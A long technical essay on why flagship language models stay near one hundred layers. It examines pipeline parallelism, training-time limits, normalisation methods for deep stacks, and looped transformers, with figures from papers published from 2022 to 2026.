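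Pipeline parallelism, which puts consecutive groups of layers on different chips, doesn't shorten the wait for a new token, but it helps with long prompts because a model can process them in chunks, with different chips working on different chunks. In SGLang's tests, eight chips processed 1.45 to 1.72 times as much prompt text when each held its own group of K3's layers as when every layer was split across all eight. When K3 generates an answer, it usually has only one new token to process at a time, which is too little work to keep all eight chips busy.

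### How a pipeline trains many layers at once

During training, the text already exists, so the model can process each token without first generating the one before it. Developers process millions of tokens in a batch, then adjust the weights once. They care much more about how many tokens the chips process per second than about how long a single token takes.

Although a model's layers run in order, a deeper model can use more chips in training because a developer can divide it into more stages and put each on its own group of chips. The developer splits each batch into smaller micro-batches and sends them through the stages one after another. The schedule below has three stages and four micro-batches. F1 is the forward pass of the first micro-batch through a stage, and B1 is its backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. For simplicity, each pass takes one unit of time.

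```
time       1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10  11  12
stage 1   F1  F2  F3  F4   .   .   .   .  B1  B2  B3  B4
stage 2    .  F1  F2  F3  F4   .   .  B1  B2  B3  B4   .
stage 3    .   .  F1  F2  F3  F4  B1  B2  B3  B4   .   .
```

From time 3 to 4, and again from 9 to 10, all three stages work at once on different micro-batches. The dots are idle time, which engineers call the pipeline bubble. We can work out its size for p stages and m micro-batches by looking at the last stage:

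1. Before its first forward pass, it waits for the other p − 1 stages.
2. After its last backward pass, it waits for those p − 1 stages to finish theirs, so it is idle for 2(p − 1) units in total.
3. It works for 2m units, one forward and one backward pass for each micro-batch.
4. The ratio of idle time to working time is therefore (p − 1)/m.

In the schedule above, this ratio is 2/4, so the chips are idle for half as long as they work, or a third of the total time. With 40 micro-batches instead of four, the ratio would be 5%. If the developer then doubled the depth and used six stages of the same size, the ratio would rise to 12.5%. The deeper model would train on twice as many chips with only a moderate loss of efficiency.

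The number of micro-batches is limited, because very small ones use chips poorly and very large batches train a model less efficiently per token. One way to shrink the idle time without adding micro-batches is to give each chip several separate groups of layers, so that every micro-batch passes through the chips several times. Each visit is shorter, so the pipeline fills up faster, and with V groups per chip the ratio falls to (p − 1)/(V·m).

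In another method, Qi and colleagues removed the bubble entirely by splitting the backward pass into two parts. The first computes a signal that the previous stage needs before it can continue. The second computes the changes to the stage's own weights, which no other stage needs, so it can be postponed until the chip would otherwise be idle. This method requires at least 2p − 1 micro-batches and about twice as much memory. Since such schedules are available, idle time is a weak reason to keep models shallow.

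### Why Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers

Pipelines work best when every stage takes the same amount of time, since the slowest one holds up the rest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows that this can influence the exact number of layers. Meta split each layer of its 405B model across eight chips in the same server, where links are fastest, and divided the stack of layers into 16 stages. It ran 64 copies of this setup in parallel on 8,192 chips, and later 128 copies on 16,384.

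The first stage also has to hold the embedding table, and the last has to compute the predictions and the loss. To balance the load, Meta took one layer away from each of these two stages. This left the first group of layers on the first stage with only the embedding table, and the last group on the last stage with only the output calculation, so an ordinary group must hold a single layer. The arithmetic then works out if each of the 16 stages has eight groups:

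16 × 8 − 2 = 126.

Meta doesn't spell out this calculation, but it follows from the description. With the same 16 stages, the nearest other layer counts that fit the pattern are 110 and 142. Meta's scaling experiments had suggested a model with about 402 billion parameters but no precise depth, and the loss depends so little on the model's shape that two layers more or fewer would make no noticeable difference. Meta could therefore choose the final number of layers to suit the pipeline.

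The idle-time formula also agrees with Meta's results. If each micro-batch is one text of 8,192 tokens, every copy had 32 micro-batches at first and 16 after Meta doubled the number of chips. The ratio of idle to working time rises from 15/(8 × 32), or 6%, to 15/(8 × 16), or 12%. That alone would lower the speed Meta achieved from 43% to about 41% of the chips' theoretical maximum, which is what Meta measured. Without the eight groups per stage, the chips with 16 micro-batches per copy would have been idle for almost as long as they worked.

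Equal pipeline stages are convenient but not required. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, a prime number, so they can't be divided evenly among several stages. For long prompts, SGLang puts 12 of Kimi K3's layers on each of seven chips and the remaining nine on the eighth. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes software that the Ling 2.0 developers built to let each stage hold a different number of layers, or none. They needed it because Ling's first few layers are dense and take a different amount of time and memory from the layers with experts. Pipelines can therefore explain small adjustments to a model's depth, such as 126 layers instead of 128, but not why the model doesn't have 250.

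### The limit on very large training runs

Pipelines keep chips busy, but they can't make a single training step arbitrarily short. Each batch has to go through all layers forwards and backwards, and the next batch has to wait until the weights have changed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could become before these two dependencies stop it. Their main estimate for dense models goes as follows:

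1. In their simplified model, each layer needs four matrix multiplications in sequence, two forwards and two backwards. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, however many chips share it.
2. With 100 layers, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps.
3. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
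4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 430 trillion parameters.
5. Training takes six operations per parameter and token, or about 2 × 10³¹ in total.

Step 3 implies that doubling the number of layers halves the number of training steps, and therefore both the amount of text a run can process and the size of the largest model it can train. The limit on compute falls to a quarter, because it is proportional to (b/L)², where b is the number of tokens in a batch and L is the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect batch size and depth to grow at similar rates, so they treat b/L as constant.

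Training would become inefficient well before this. At around 10²⁸ operations per training run, chips with H100-era links start to spend a substantial part of their time moving data instead of calculating. That is about 260 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If training compute grows 4.2 times a year, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, the largest runs would reach this level around the end of 2027.

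Neither limit explains why depth has stayed near one hundred. In the training runs that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph examined, a single matrix multiplication on one chip took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a delay of a few microseconds hardly mattered. If training time had been the only concern, developers could have built much deeper models at any point since GPT-3.

For future runs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph recommend larger batches and "shorter and fatter" models, which they hope could allow training runs many orders of magnitude larger. Liu and Gore's formula suggests a much smaller gain from shape alone. A model with half the best depth has a compute limit four times as high but needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss, for a net gain of about 2.7 times. The net gain peaks at about 3 times, at a third of the best depth, and shrinks for shallower models. The gain could be larger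 if very shallow models do better than the formula predicts, as Kaplan's results suggest.

Larger batches look more promising. Meta has already trained a 126-layer model with 16 million tokens per batch. That makes the ratio of batch size to layers, b/L, about three times as high as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, and raises the limit about tenfold. They find that training could stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³³ operations if, optimistically, the useful batch size grows much faster with compute. Depth would then have almost no effect on training time.

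Newer hardware mostly helps with the earlier, softer limit. A server with H100s connects eight chips at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, while the GB200 NVL72 connects 72 at twice that speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated an even better case, in which any number of H100s could communicate as fast as the eight in one server. Efficiency then dropped at 4 × 10²⁹ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁸. To reach 5 × 10³¹, they also had to assume that all delays were ten times shorter, which they consider about the most that anything like current technology could achieve.

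Depth already slows down reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models to reason. The model writes many solutions, one token at a time, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck. At the best speed they calculated for the slower network, DeepSeek-V3 takes over 7 minutes to write a solution of 30,000 tokens. With 122 layers of the same width, it would take almost 15 minutes.

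## Keeping very deep stacks trainable

Each layer takes time to compute, so developers have a reason to avoid extra layers even when those layers work well. According to the third premise, extra layers often work badly, because a deep stack trains unstably or its later layers learn to do little. Instability was an obstacle to training deep versions of the original transformer. Researchers have since trained models with hundreds of layers, so instability no longer rules out great depth, but a much deeper flagship model would still be a risky investment.

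### How signals grow and fade

Suppose each layer multiplied the size of its input by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.1, a signal would be about 9,400 times larger after 96 layers. With a factor of 0.9, it would shrink to about 1/25,000 of its size. The same problem arises in training, when the backward pass carries a signal called the gradient from the last layer to the first to work out how each weight should change. If the gradient explodes, the weights change wildly, and if it vanishes, the early layers stop learning.

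The residual stream reduces this danger. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, both the signal and the gradient have a direct path past every layer. But the sum grows with each addition, so the model has to rescale it somewhere. The original transformer rescaled the stream after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. GPT-2 and most later models use pre-norm, which rescales only the copy that each part of a layer reads:

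```
post-norm:  x = norm( x + f(x) )
pre-norm:   x = x + f( norm(x) )
```

Here f is an attention or feed-forward part, so each layer makes two additions. We can compare the two arrangements by assuming that the token's embedding and every output of f have size 1 and point in unrelated directions, so the squares of their sizes add up.

With post-norm, the stream has size 1 before each addition and √2 after it. The rescaling then divides the whole stream by √2, including what earlier layers wrote. This happens twice per layer, which halves the strength of the direct path, so only 1/2^L of it remains after L layers. With pre-norm, nothing shrinks the direct path, but the stream grows to √(2L + 1) after L layers, so each new output changes its direction less than the one before.

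| Layers | Post-norm: strength left on the direct path | Pre-norm: size of the stream | Pre-norm: turn made by the last addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/64 | 3.6 | 16° |
| 48 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.8 | 5.8° |
| 96 | 10⁻²⁹ | 13.9 | 4.1° |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³⁰¹ | 44.7 | 1.3° |

Real post-norm models do better than this, because gradients also travel through the layers and the layers can learn to produce smaller outputs. Still, the calculation shows why post-norm worked well enough for the six-layer stacks of 2017 but caused trouble in deeper ones.

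Pre-norm layers can compensate for their shrinking influence by producing larger outputs. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a layer following L outputs of size 1 needs an output of size √L to overwrite what is in the residual stream. Layer outputs do grow with depth in trained models, but this makes the stream larger still, so later layers need even larger outputs to have the same influence.

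### A thousand layers in 2022

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *DeepNet*, found a way to make post-norm work at great depth. Their method, DeepNorm, multiplies the stream by a constant α greater than 1 before adding the new output:

x = norm(α·x + f(x))

With α = 4, each addition would weaken the direct path by 3% instead of 29%, so after 96 layers 0.3% of it would remain, rather than a fraction of about 10⁻²⁹. Training also starts with smaller weights, so that early updates can't change the model too much at once.

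Wang and colleagues at Microsoft trained translation models with up to 1,000 layers. The deepest had 2,500 attention and feed-forward parts, which fits 500 layers for reading the source sentence, with two parts each, and 500 for writing the translation, with three each. Across 7,482 translation directions, a 200-layer version with 3.2 billion parameters beat a 48-layer model with 12 billion by 5 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. This shows that a 200-layer model can perform well, but the two models differed in more than depth, so it doesn't show how much the depth contributed.

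Language model developers instead kept pre-norm, which trained reliably without such adjustments, and accepted that each later layer would have less influence.

### The Curse of Depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak later layers found in many models to pre-norm. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its typical size, σ. When σ is large, a small change in the stream barely changes the layer's normalised input, so the layer's output barely changes either. The change passes through almost as if the layer were not there.

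The severity of this problem depends on how fast the stream grows. The paper's abstract says the variance, σ², grows exponentially with depth, but the proof shows only that the growth is somewhere between linear and exponential. If it is exponential, the bound on how strongly the whole stack can respond to a change in its input stays finite however many layers there are, so beyond some depth new layers do almost nothing. If it is linear, the bound keeps rising and extra layers can keep contributing. The simple calculation above gives linear growth. The variance in trained models grows faster than that, but the proof doesn't establish how much faster.

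Sun, Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and measured the change in their MMLU scores. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually made little difference. BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, instead depended on its late layers and could lose early ones with little effect. The MMLU scores probably understate the damage, because removing layers harms mathematics far more than multiple-choice answers. They also tested BERT-Large, which is a different kind of model, on a different task.

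Their cleaner comparison used two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. The same reversal appeared, so the placement of normalisation affects which layers matter. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32. The variance at the last layer rose with depth, and the layers of deeper models were less useful on average. It also notes that gradients can remain stable while this happens, so a deep pre-norm model may train smoothly even though some of its layers contribute little.

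### A rescaling that lowers the loss

Sun, Song and colleagues propose a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer number l by √l. Layer 4 therefore receives half the usual input, and layer 100 receives a tenth. In their 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the final layer was about 25 with this scaling, compared with 175 under ordinary pre-norm.

The table shows the perplexity of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better. Mix-LN uses post-norm in some layers and pre-norm in others.

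| Method | 130M | 250M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 26.95 | failed | failed | failed |
| DeepNorm | 27.17 | 22.77 | failed | failed |
| Mix-LN | 26.07 | 21.39 | failed | failed |
| Pre-norm | 26.73 | 21.92 | 19.58 | 17.02 |
| Pre-norm with LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 | 18.20 | 15.71 |

At 7 billion parameters, the rescaling lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, a very large gain. But that model was trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, and a fully trained one might benefit less. The gain also depends on the baseline. At the two smallest sizes, ordinary pre-norm models achieved 60% to 70% of the improvement when Sun, Song and colleagues gave them the smaller starting weights that GPT-2 already used.

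Rescaling may help simply by making training steadier, and it is doubtful that the gain comes from late layers contributing more. If a layer's output shrinks along with its input, layer 100 adds a vector of size 0.1 to a stream of size 2.3, counting one addition per layer. That is a share of about 4%, compared with 10% under plain pre-norm. Sun, Song and colleagues found that removing late layers hurt their rescaled 130-million-parameter model more than the model without rescaling. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that rescaling moved computation towards earlier layers and did not improve the use of depth on any of three measures.

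### Settings that survive a change of depth

Searching for the best learning rate on a full-size model takes too much compute, so developers tune a small model and carry its settings over. This works only if the best settings stay the same as the model grows. A method called μP keeps them stable as width increases. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends μP to depth with a set of rules called CompleteP. Its central rule is to multiply each part's output by a factor inversely proportional to the number of layers before adding it to the stream.

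A factor of 1/√L would already keep the stream at a constant size when training starts. Dey and colleagues use a toy model to explain why that isn't enough. Each layer of the model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and adds L^(−a)·w₂·w₁·x to the stream x, where a is ½ for the 1/√L rule and 1 for CompleteP.

1. If training changes both weights by δ, the layer's output changes by L^(−a)·(w₁δ + w₂δ + δ²)·x.
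2. The L layers together should change the result by a fixed amount, so each should contribute about 1/L. This requires δ to be proportional to L^(a−1).
3. The δ² term is then smaller than the other two by a factor of L^(a−1).
4. With a = ½ and 100 layers, that factor is 1/10, and it keeps shrinking with depth. With a = 1 it doesn't depend on depth at all.

The δ² term is the part of the change that depends on both weights moving together. Without it, a layer responds to training almost linearly, which the paper's title calls "lazy". The best settings for a shallow model, where the term matters, are then no longer the best for a deep one.

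Of four sets of rules tested on models with 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate stable as depth changed. Dey and colleagues then compared models of different shapes, each with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings. The table gives the loss for the best shape and the deepest.

| Training rules | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
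| μP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

CompleteP halved the penalty for extreme depth. It saved 11.8% of the training compute for the 32-layer model and 34.4% for the 179-layer one. To stay within 1% of the best loss, a model needed an aspect ratio of at least 38.7 under μP but only 11.8 under CompleteP. At this size, that raises the maximum depth from about 44 layers to nearly 100.

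These results help explain why Fahim and Karim's deep, narrow models did so poorly. Their 80-layer model with a billion parameters was 0.157 nats worse than their best, while the 179-layer CompleteP model was only 0.044 worse. The two teams used different text, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but unsuitable training settings probably caused much of the apparent penalty for depth. Dey and colleagues make the same objection to Kaplan's experiments.

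However, better settings did not make a deeper model the best choice. The best aspect ratio was the same under μP and CompleteP, and the best depth rose only from 16 layers to 32 while the number of parameters grew thirtyfold. With CompleteP, making a model deeper than the optimum raises its loss less. This helps developers who want depth for another reason, such as running the model on hardware with little memory, which can load a narrow model one layer at a time.

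### DeepSeek's constrained connections

Two newer remedies change how layers pass information to one another. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four state vectors, called streams, for each token, an approach that comes from an earlier design called hyper-connections. It also mixes the streams after each attention or feed-forward part, using a 4 × 4 matrix of weights.

The tables are a new source of instability because their effects multiply together. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 30-layer model with 27 billion parameters, trained at DeepSeek, the tables together could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. An average gain of 14% at each of the model's 60 attention and feed-forward parts is enough to produce that. The loss suddenly rose about 12,000 steps into a run of 50,000.

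The solution is to allow only tables with no negative entries in which every row and every column sums to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and their total stays the same. For example, if two streams hold 10 and 2, a table with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) gives 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12. Multiplying two such tables gives another of the same kind, so both properties hold at any depth. The model produces each table by alternately rescaling its rows and columns for 20 rounds. This leaves a small error, so the largest gain was 1.6 rather than exactly 1.

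The constrained version lowered the loss by 0.021 compared with an ordinary residual stream and raised GSM8K accuracy from 46.7% to 53.8%, but it lengthened training by 6.7%. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model that adopted a modified form, also with four streams.

DeepSeek kept 61 layers after adopting this method, but that is weak evidence about whether instability had limited the depth of its models. The method fixes an instability that hyper-connections had introduced, and the ordinary model in the same experiments trained smoothly. Xie and colleagues published tests only on models with 12 to 30 layers, and never varied depth alone. The method improved models at a given depth, which seems to have been DeepSeek's goal.

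### Attention over earlier layers

Moonshot's Kimi team attacked the growth of the stream directly. In an ordinary model, every layer reads the plain sum of everything written before it. With the method in *Attention Residuals* (2026), each attention or feed-forward part chooses how much weight to give each earlier output, much as ordinary attention chooses among tokens:

1. Each part has a learned query vector.
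2. It compares the query with the embedding and every earlier output, after rescaling them so that large outputs have no advantage.
3. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one.
4. Its input is the weighted average of the original outputs.

An average can't be larger than its largest term, so a layer's input no longer grows just because more layers come before it. A late layer can also retrieve an early layer's output without separating it from everything added later.

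Storing every output adds a lot of overhead when the layers sit on different chips. The version meant for large models therefore adds outputs together as usual within blocks and applies the weights only to the block totals, of which there are usually about eight. This adds less than 4% to training time with pipeline parallelism and less than 2% to the time the model takes to generate text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from another developer that uses blocks of four layers.

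In models with 12 to 17 layers, the block version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. Moonshot then trained a 27-layer model with 48 billion total parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Scores rose most on difficult science questions (from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond) and mathematics (from 53.5 to 57.1), and less on knowledge tests such as MMLU (from 73.5 to 74.6). We would expect this pattern if the new connections help later layers build on earlier ones, but comparing a single pair of models isn't enough to establish that they do.

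### Why Kimi K3 is deeper than K2

Moonshot also tested whether Attention Residuals change the best shape for a model. It trained 25 small models with them and 25 without, all with equal compute and about 230 million active parameters, varying the aspect ratio and the number of attention heads. The best aspect ratio was about 45 with Attention Residuals and about 60 without. At a fixed number of parameters, the lower ratio means about 21% more layers.

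The new connections therefore favour deeper, narrower models, but only mildly. The grid tried ratios in steps of 15, and the ordinary models' loss rose by just 0.004 nats when the ratio went from 60 to 45, so chance could account for part of the shift in the optimum. *Attention Residuals* also does not recommend deeper models for actual use, because they take longer to respond.

Even so, a shift of this size is consistent with Kimi K3's depth. Going by the trend across open models, K3's extra active parameters alone would have raised the layer count from K2's 61 to about 83. Adding 21% for Attention Residuals gives about 100, and K3's 93 layers fall between the two estimates. Most of the increase probably comes from the larger active size, with Attention Residuals making Moonshot AI willing to go somewhat deeper. Moonshot presents Attention Residuals as one of K3's two main architectural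 updates, meant to improve how information flows through the layers. K3's aspect ratio of 77 is still well above the 45 that worked best for the small models.

### Could a flagship have 250 layers?

The best recent evidence on very deep models comes from *LayerRoPE* (2026), which reports tests with up to 512 layers. It searches separately for the best learning rate for each method at each depth, and the lack of such a search weakened many earlier studies.

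| Method | What happened as depth increased |
|---|---|
| Post-norm | training diverged from 192 layers |
| Peri-norm (rescales each part's input and output) | loss worsened beyond 96 layers |
| LayerNorm Scaling | loss worsened beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-norm | loss stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512 |
| DeepNorm | loss improved at every depth |
| LayerRoPE (widens the residual stream) | loss improved and was the lowest at every depth |

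Ordinary pre-norm thus kept improving up to about twice the depth of any flagship model with a published layer count. DeepNorm was the strongest of the older methods here, although it had failed at 350 million parameters in tests by Sun, Song and colleagues. Those tests used one learning rate for all methods at each model size, which may have been wrong for DeepNorm. LayerNorm Scaling was designed to fix the Curse of Depth in pre-norm models, but it did worse than ordinary pre-norm once models became very deep.

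Instability could discourage a developer from trying 250 layers, but it can't explain why so many later models have about 60, since the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B trained successfully in 2024. Developers can afford to search over learning rates at every depth only for small models, and success there doesn't guarantee success in a run that costs many millions of dollars. Some failures appear only late in training. Mix-LN's developers tested it on a billion-parameter model for 50,000 steps, but it failed when Sun, Song and colleagues trained for 100,000. In DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model, the unconstrained hyper-connections worked for thousands of steps before the loss jumped.

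Developers of large models take this risk seriously. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large dense model trained on Huawei's chips. Its developers expected depth to make training less stable and could not risk a failed run, so they adopted their own form of normalisation. It rescales each part's output before adding it to the stream, and makes these outputs smaller at the start of training in deeper models. DeepSeek's published experiments tested its constrained connections at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Moonshot trained five small models and then one with 48 billion parameters before building K3. A flagship model with 250 layers would need a similar series of trials.

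The gain would have to justify that effort, and so far it looks modest. CompleteP did not change the best depth, and Attention Residuals raised it by about a fifth. Both papers give response time as the reason a developer might still prefer a shallower model. Even with a proven recipe for training 250 layers, a developer would therefore have to decide whether users would accept slower responses.

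## Running the same layers more than once

A developer can lengthen the forward pass without adding layers by running each token through some of the existing layers again. Researchers call such a model a looped transformer, or say it has recurrent depth. GLM-5.4, which repeats 28 layers, is a large example. Looping avoids storing more weights, but each token takes about as long as it would in an ordinary transformer with that many separate layers, and training can become less stable.

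### How a looped model processes a token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. It produces a token as follows:

1. Two opening layers process the text once and give a vector e for each token.
2. The model creates a second vector, s, filled with random numbers.
3. A matrix merges e and s into one vector of the usual width. This vector passes through a block of four layers, and the result becomes the new s.
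4. The model repeats step 3 a chosen number of times, always with the same weights.
5. Two closing layers turn the final s into a prediction of the next token.

With 32 passes through the block, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B has. The model outputs no tokens between passes. The block receives e again on each pass, so it can revise s without losing information about the text. In training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32, which is why the same weights work at many depths.

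### Stored layers, executed layers and parameters

An ordinary transformer runs each stored layer once, so the number of layers it runs and its width together determine its parameter count. Looping lets a model run more layers than it stores. The table compares three models of equal width d, using the earlier estimates of 12d² weights per layer and two operations per weight.

| | k layers, run once | k layers, run r times | k·r layers, run once |
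|---|---|---|---|
| Stored layers | k | k | k·r |
| Executed layers | k | k·r | k·r |
| Parameters | 12·k·d² | 12·k·d² | 12·k·r·d² |
| Operations per token | 24·k·d² | 24·k·r·d² | 24·k·r·d² |

The looped model needs as much memory for its weights as the small model but as much arithmetic as the large one. Huginn's repeated block has about 1.5 billion weights, and its four other layers have another 1.5 billion. Processing a token with 32 passes through the block therefore uses 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 = 49.5 billion weights, counting repeats. Geiping and colleagues compare the computation needed to run Huginn to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. Training took less computation, about as much as for a 32-billion-parameter model, because they sent the training signal back through only the last eight passes.

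Generation slows almost exactly in proportion to the number of layers executed. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports that Huginn generated 726 tokens per second with 8 passes (36 layers), 380 with 16 passes (68 layers) and 201 with 32 passes (132 layers). From 8 to 32 passes, the number of executed layers rises 3.7-fold and the speed falls 3.6-fold.

Small models on phones can be an exception. The survey cites tests on an iPhone 13 of a 125-million-parameter model with 30 layers. One run took 15.6 milliseconds. Running every layer twice in a row took 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with 60 separate layers took 29.0. This is probably because reading weights takes most of the time, and the chip can keep a layer's weights in its fastest memory for the second run. Each of these layers takes up at most 8 megabytes, but a GPT-3 layer takes up 3.6 gigabytes,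 so this shortcut is much harder to use in a large model.

The memory saving is also limited. Each pass normally produces its own keys and values for attention, and the model has to keep them for all earlier tokens. The memory they take up grows with the number of executed layers, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. When Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, ran a small looped model on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, the second pass roughly doubled the peak memory for attention. He had to process long prompts in chunks to make them fit.

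### The claim that looping saves computing power

Some press reports have described looping as a way to save computation. In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, Kahn (2026) wrote that studies had found equal performance with 50% to 90% less computing power. He didn't name the studies, and the figures look more like savings in stored weights. A block that runs twice needs half the weights of an equally deep ordinary stack, and a block that runs ten times needs a tenth, but neither reduces the amount of computation.

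*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results for looping. ByteDance's Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, reportedly matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks, using about two thirds fewer parameters. But Ouro runs its layers four times, so each token uses roughly 5.6 or 10.4 billion weights, counting repeats. By this rough count, the looped models need 30% to 40% more arithmetic per token than the models they match.

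Looping can save computation if easy tokens get fewer passes. Le, Doan and colleagues describe a small model in which a selector determines whether each token gets a second pass. The model used about 25% less arithmetic than an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text, and its average accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher. Ouro also has a component that estimates after each pass whether to stop. In the released software, however, the model always runs all four passes, and the component only selects which pass supplies the prediction.

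A looped model could also save computation by writing less before it answers. Running the whole stack twice doubles the computation per token, so the model would have to write fewer than half as many tokens to use less computation overall.

### What a second pass can replace

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers tested whether 24 different layers work better than 12 layers run twice, when both models execute 24 layers in total. They started from a 24-layer design with a billion parameters and trained each model on 250 billion tokens.

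| Stored layers × passes | Perplexity (lower is better) | Questions from memory | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 × 1 | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 8 × 3 | 8.19 | 8.5% | 28.4% | 55.3% |
| 6 × 4 | 8.42 | 8.2% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

The second pass improved the 12-layer model on every measure. Compared with a model that has 24 different layers, it was worse at predicting text and recalling facts but better at simple reasoning tasks and math word problems. The simple tasks include following chains of assignments such as "a=1, c=a, d=c", and even a model with four stored layers beat the 24-layer model on them. Results on math word problems were less regular, and the models with 8 and 4 stored layers did worse than the 24-layer model.

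These results support the earlier objection that average loss underrates depth. They also suggest that many reasoning steps can use the same weights. In a separate test, a single layer run 12 times added up 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, without writing out intermediate steps. The same design run once got none right.

A model stores facts in its parameters, and running the same layers again adds no parameters. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, however many passes they run. But the looped models were much better at combining facts, for example to find the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands.

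The benefit may come partly from the repetition itself. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that made each group of four layers nearly identical to the next. It kept a perplexity of 7.38 and solved 36.4% of the math word problems, more than any of the looped models. An ordinary stack of layers may therefore be capable of more serial reasoning than it learns in usual training. That would fit the evidence that current models underuse their later layers, though this test covered only one model size.

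### How many passes are worth running

Huginn benefits from many passes through the same layers. It solved none of the GSM8K math problems with one pass, but with 32 passes it solved 35% under strict marking and 42% under more lenient marking. The number of useful passes also grew with the amount of material in the prompt. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt had no worked examples, and after about 32 passes when it had 25 to 50 examples.

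Geiping and colleagues also trained the same design with each layer running only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped version solved about five times as many GSM8K problems as the single-pass version. This comparison is less informative than Google's because the single-pass model ran only eight layers per token and used far less computation. Huginn performed about as well as the first version of OLMo 7B, an ordinary open model with twice as many parameters, but far worse than OLMo 2, which was trained on more and better data.

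Developers of more capable models have chosen fewer passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, has 22 layers and runs them twice. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) reports that more passes brought only marginal gains, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. Trained on 28 trillion tokens, the model scored 92.7% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, compared with 85.9% for its predecessor, which has about the same number of parameters. The lab also improved the training data, so looping may account for only part of the gain.

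*Nanbeige4.2-3B* also describes two attempts to reduce the resources that looping needs. Training an ordinary model first and converting it later gave clearly worse results than looping from the start. Sharing one set of keys and values between the two passes halved the memory for them but lost some of the gain from looping. Such sharing did little harm to Huginn in a conversation test, so the loss may depend on the model or on how hard the tasks are.

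The largest looped models also make few passes through their layers. Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion total parameters, makes two, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. GLM-5.4 repeats only about a third of its layers. As a result, looped models have mostly reached depths that models without looping already had. Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, executes 44 layers, counting repeats.

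### Which limits on depth remain

Looping weakens the first of the three explanations, the one about a model's shape. With a fixed number of parameters, a looped model can execute more layers without making them narrower. But this helps only if memory is the main constraint. If arithmetic per token is fixed instead, more passes still require a narrower model or fewer stored layers.

Many looped models are small because memory is limited on phones and laptops, and looping adds arithmetic without adding stored weights. Developers of flagship models have mostly made the opposite trade by using a mixture of experts, which adds stored weights without much extra arithmetic. Kimi K3 already stores 27 times as many parameters as it uses for a token. Running its layers twice would double the arithmetic for each token to save memory that Moonshot has been willing to use.

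The second explanation, time per token, applies almost unchanged to repeated layers. Chips that share a model still have to exchange partial results each time they run a layer, even if they have run it before. If Kimi K3 ran all its layers twice, its fastest speed without drafting would fall from 112 tokens per second to about 56.

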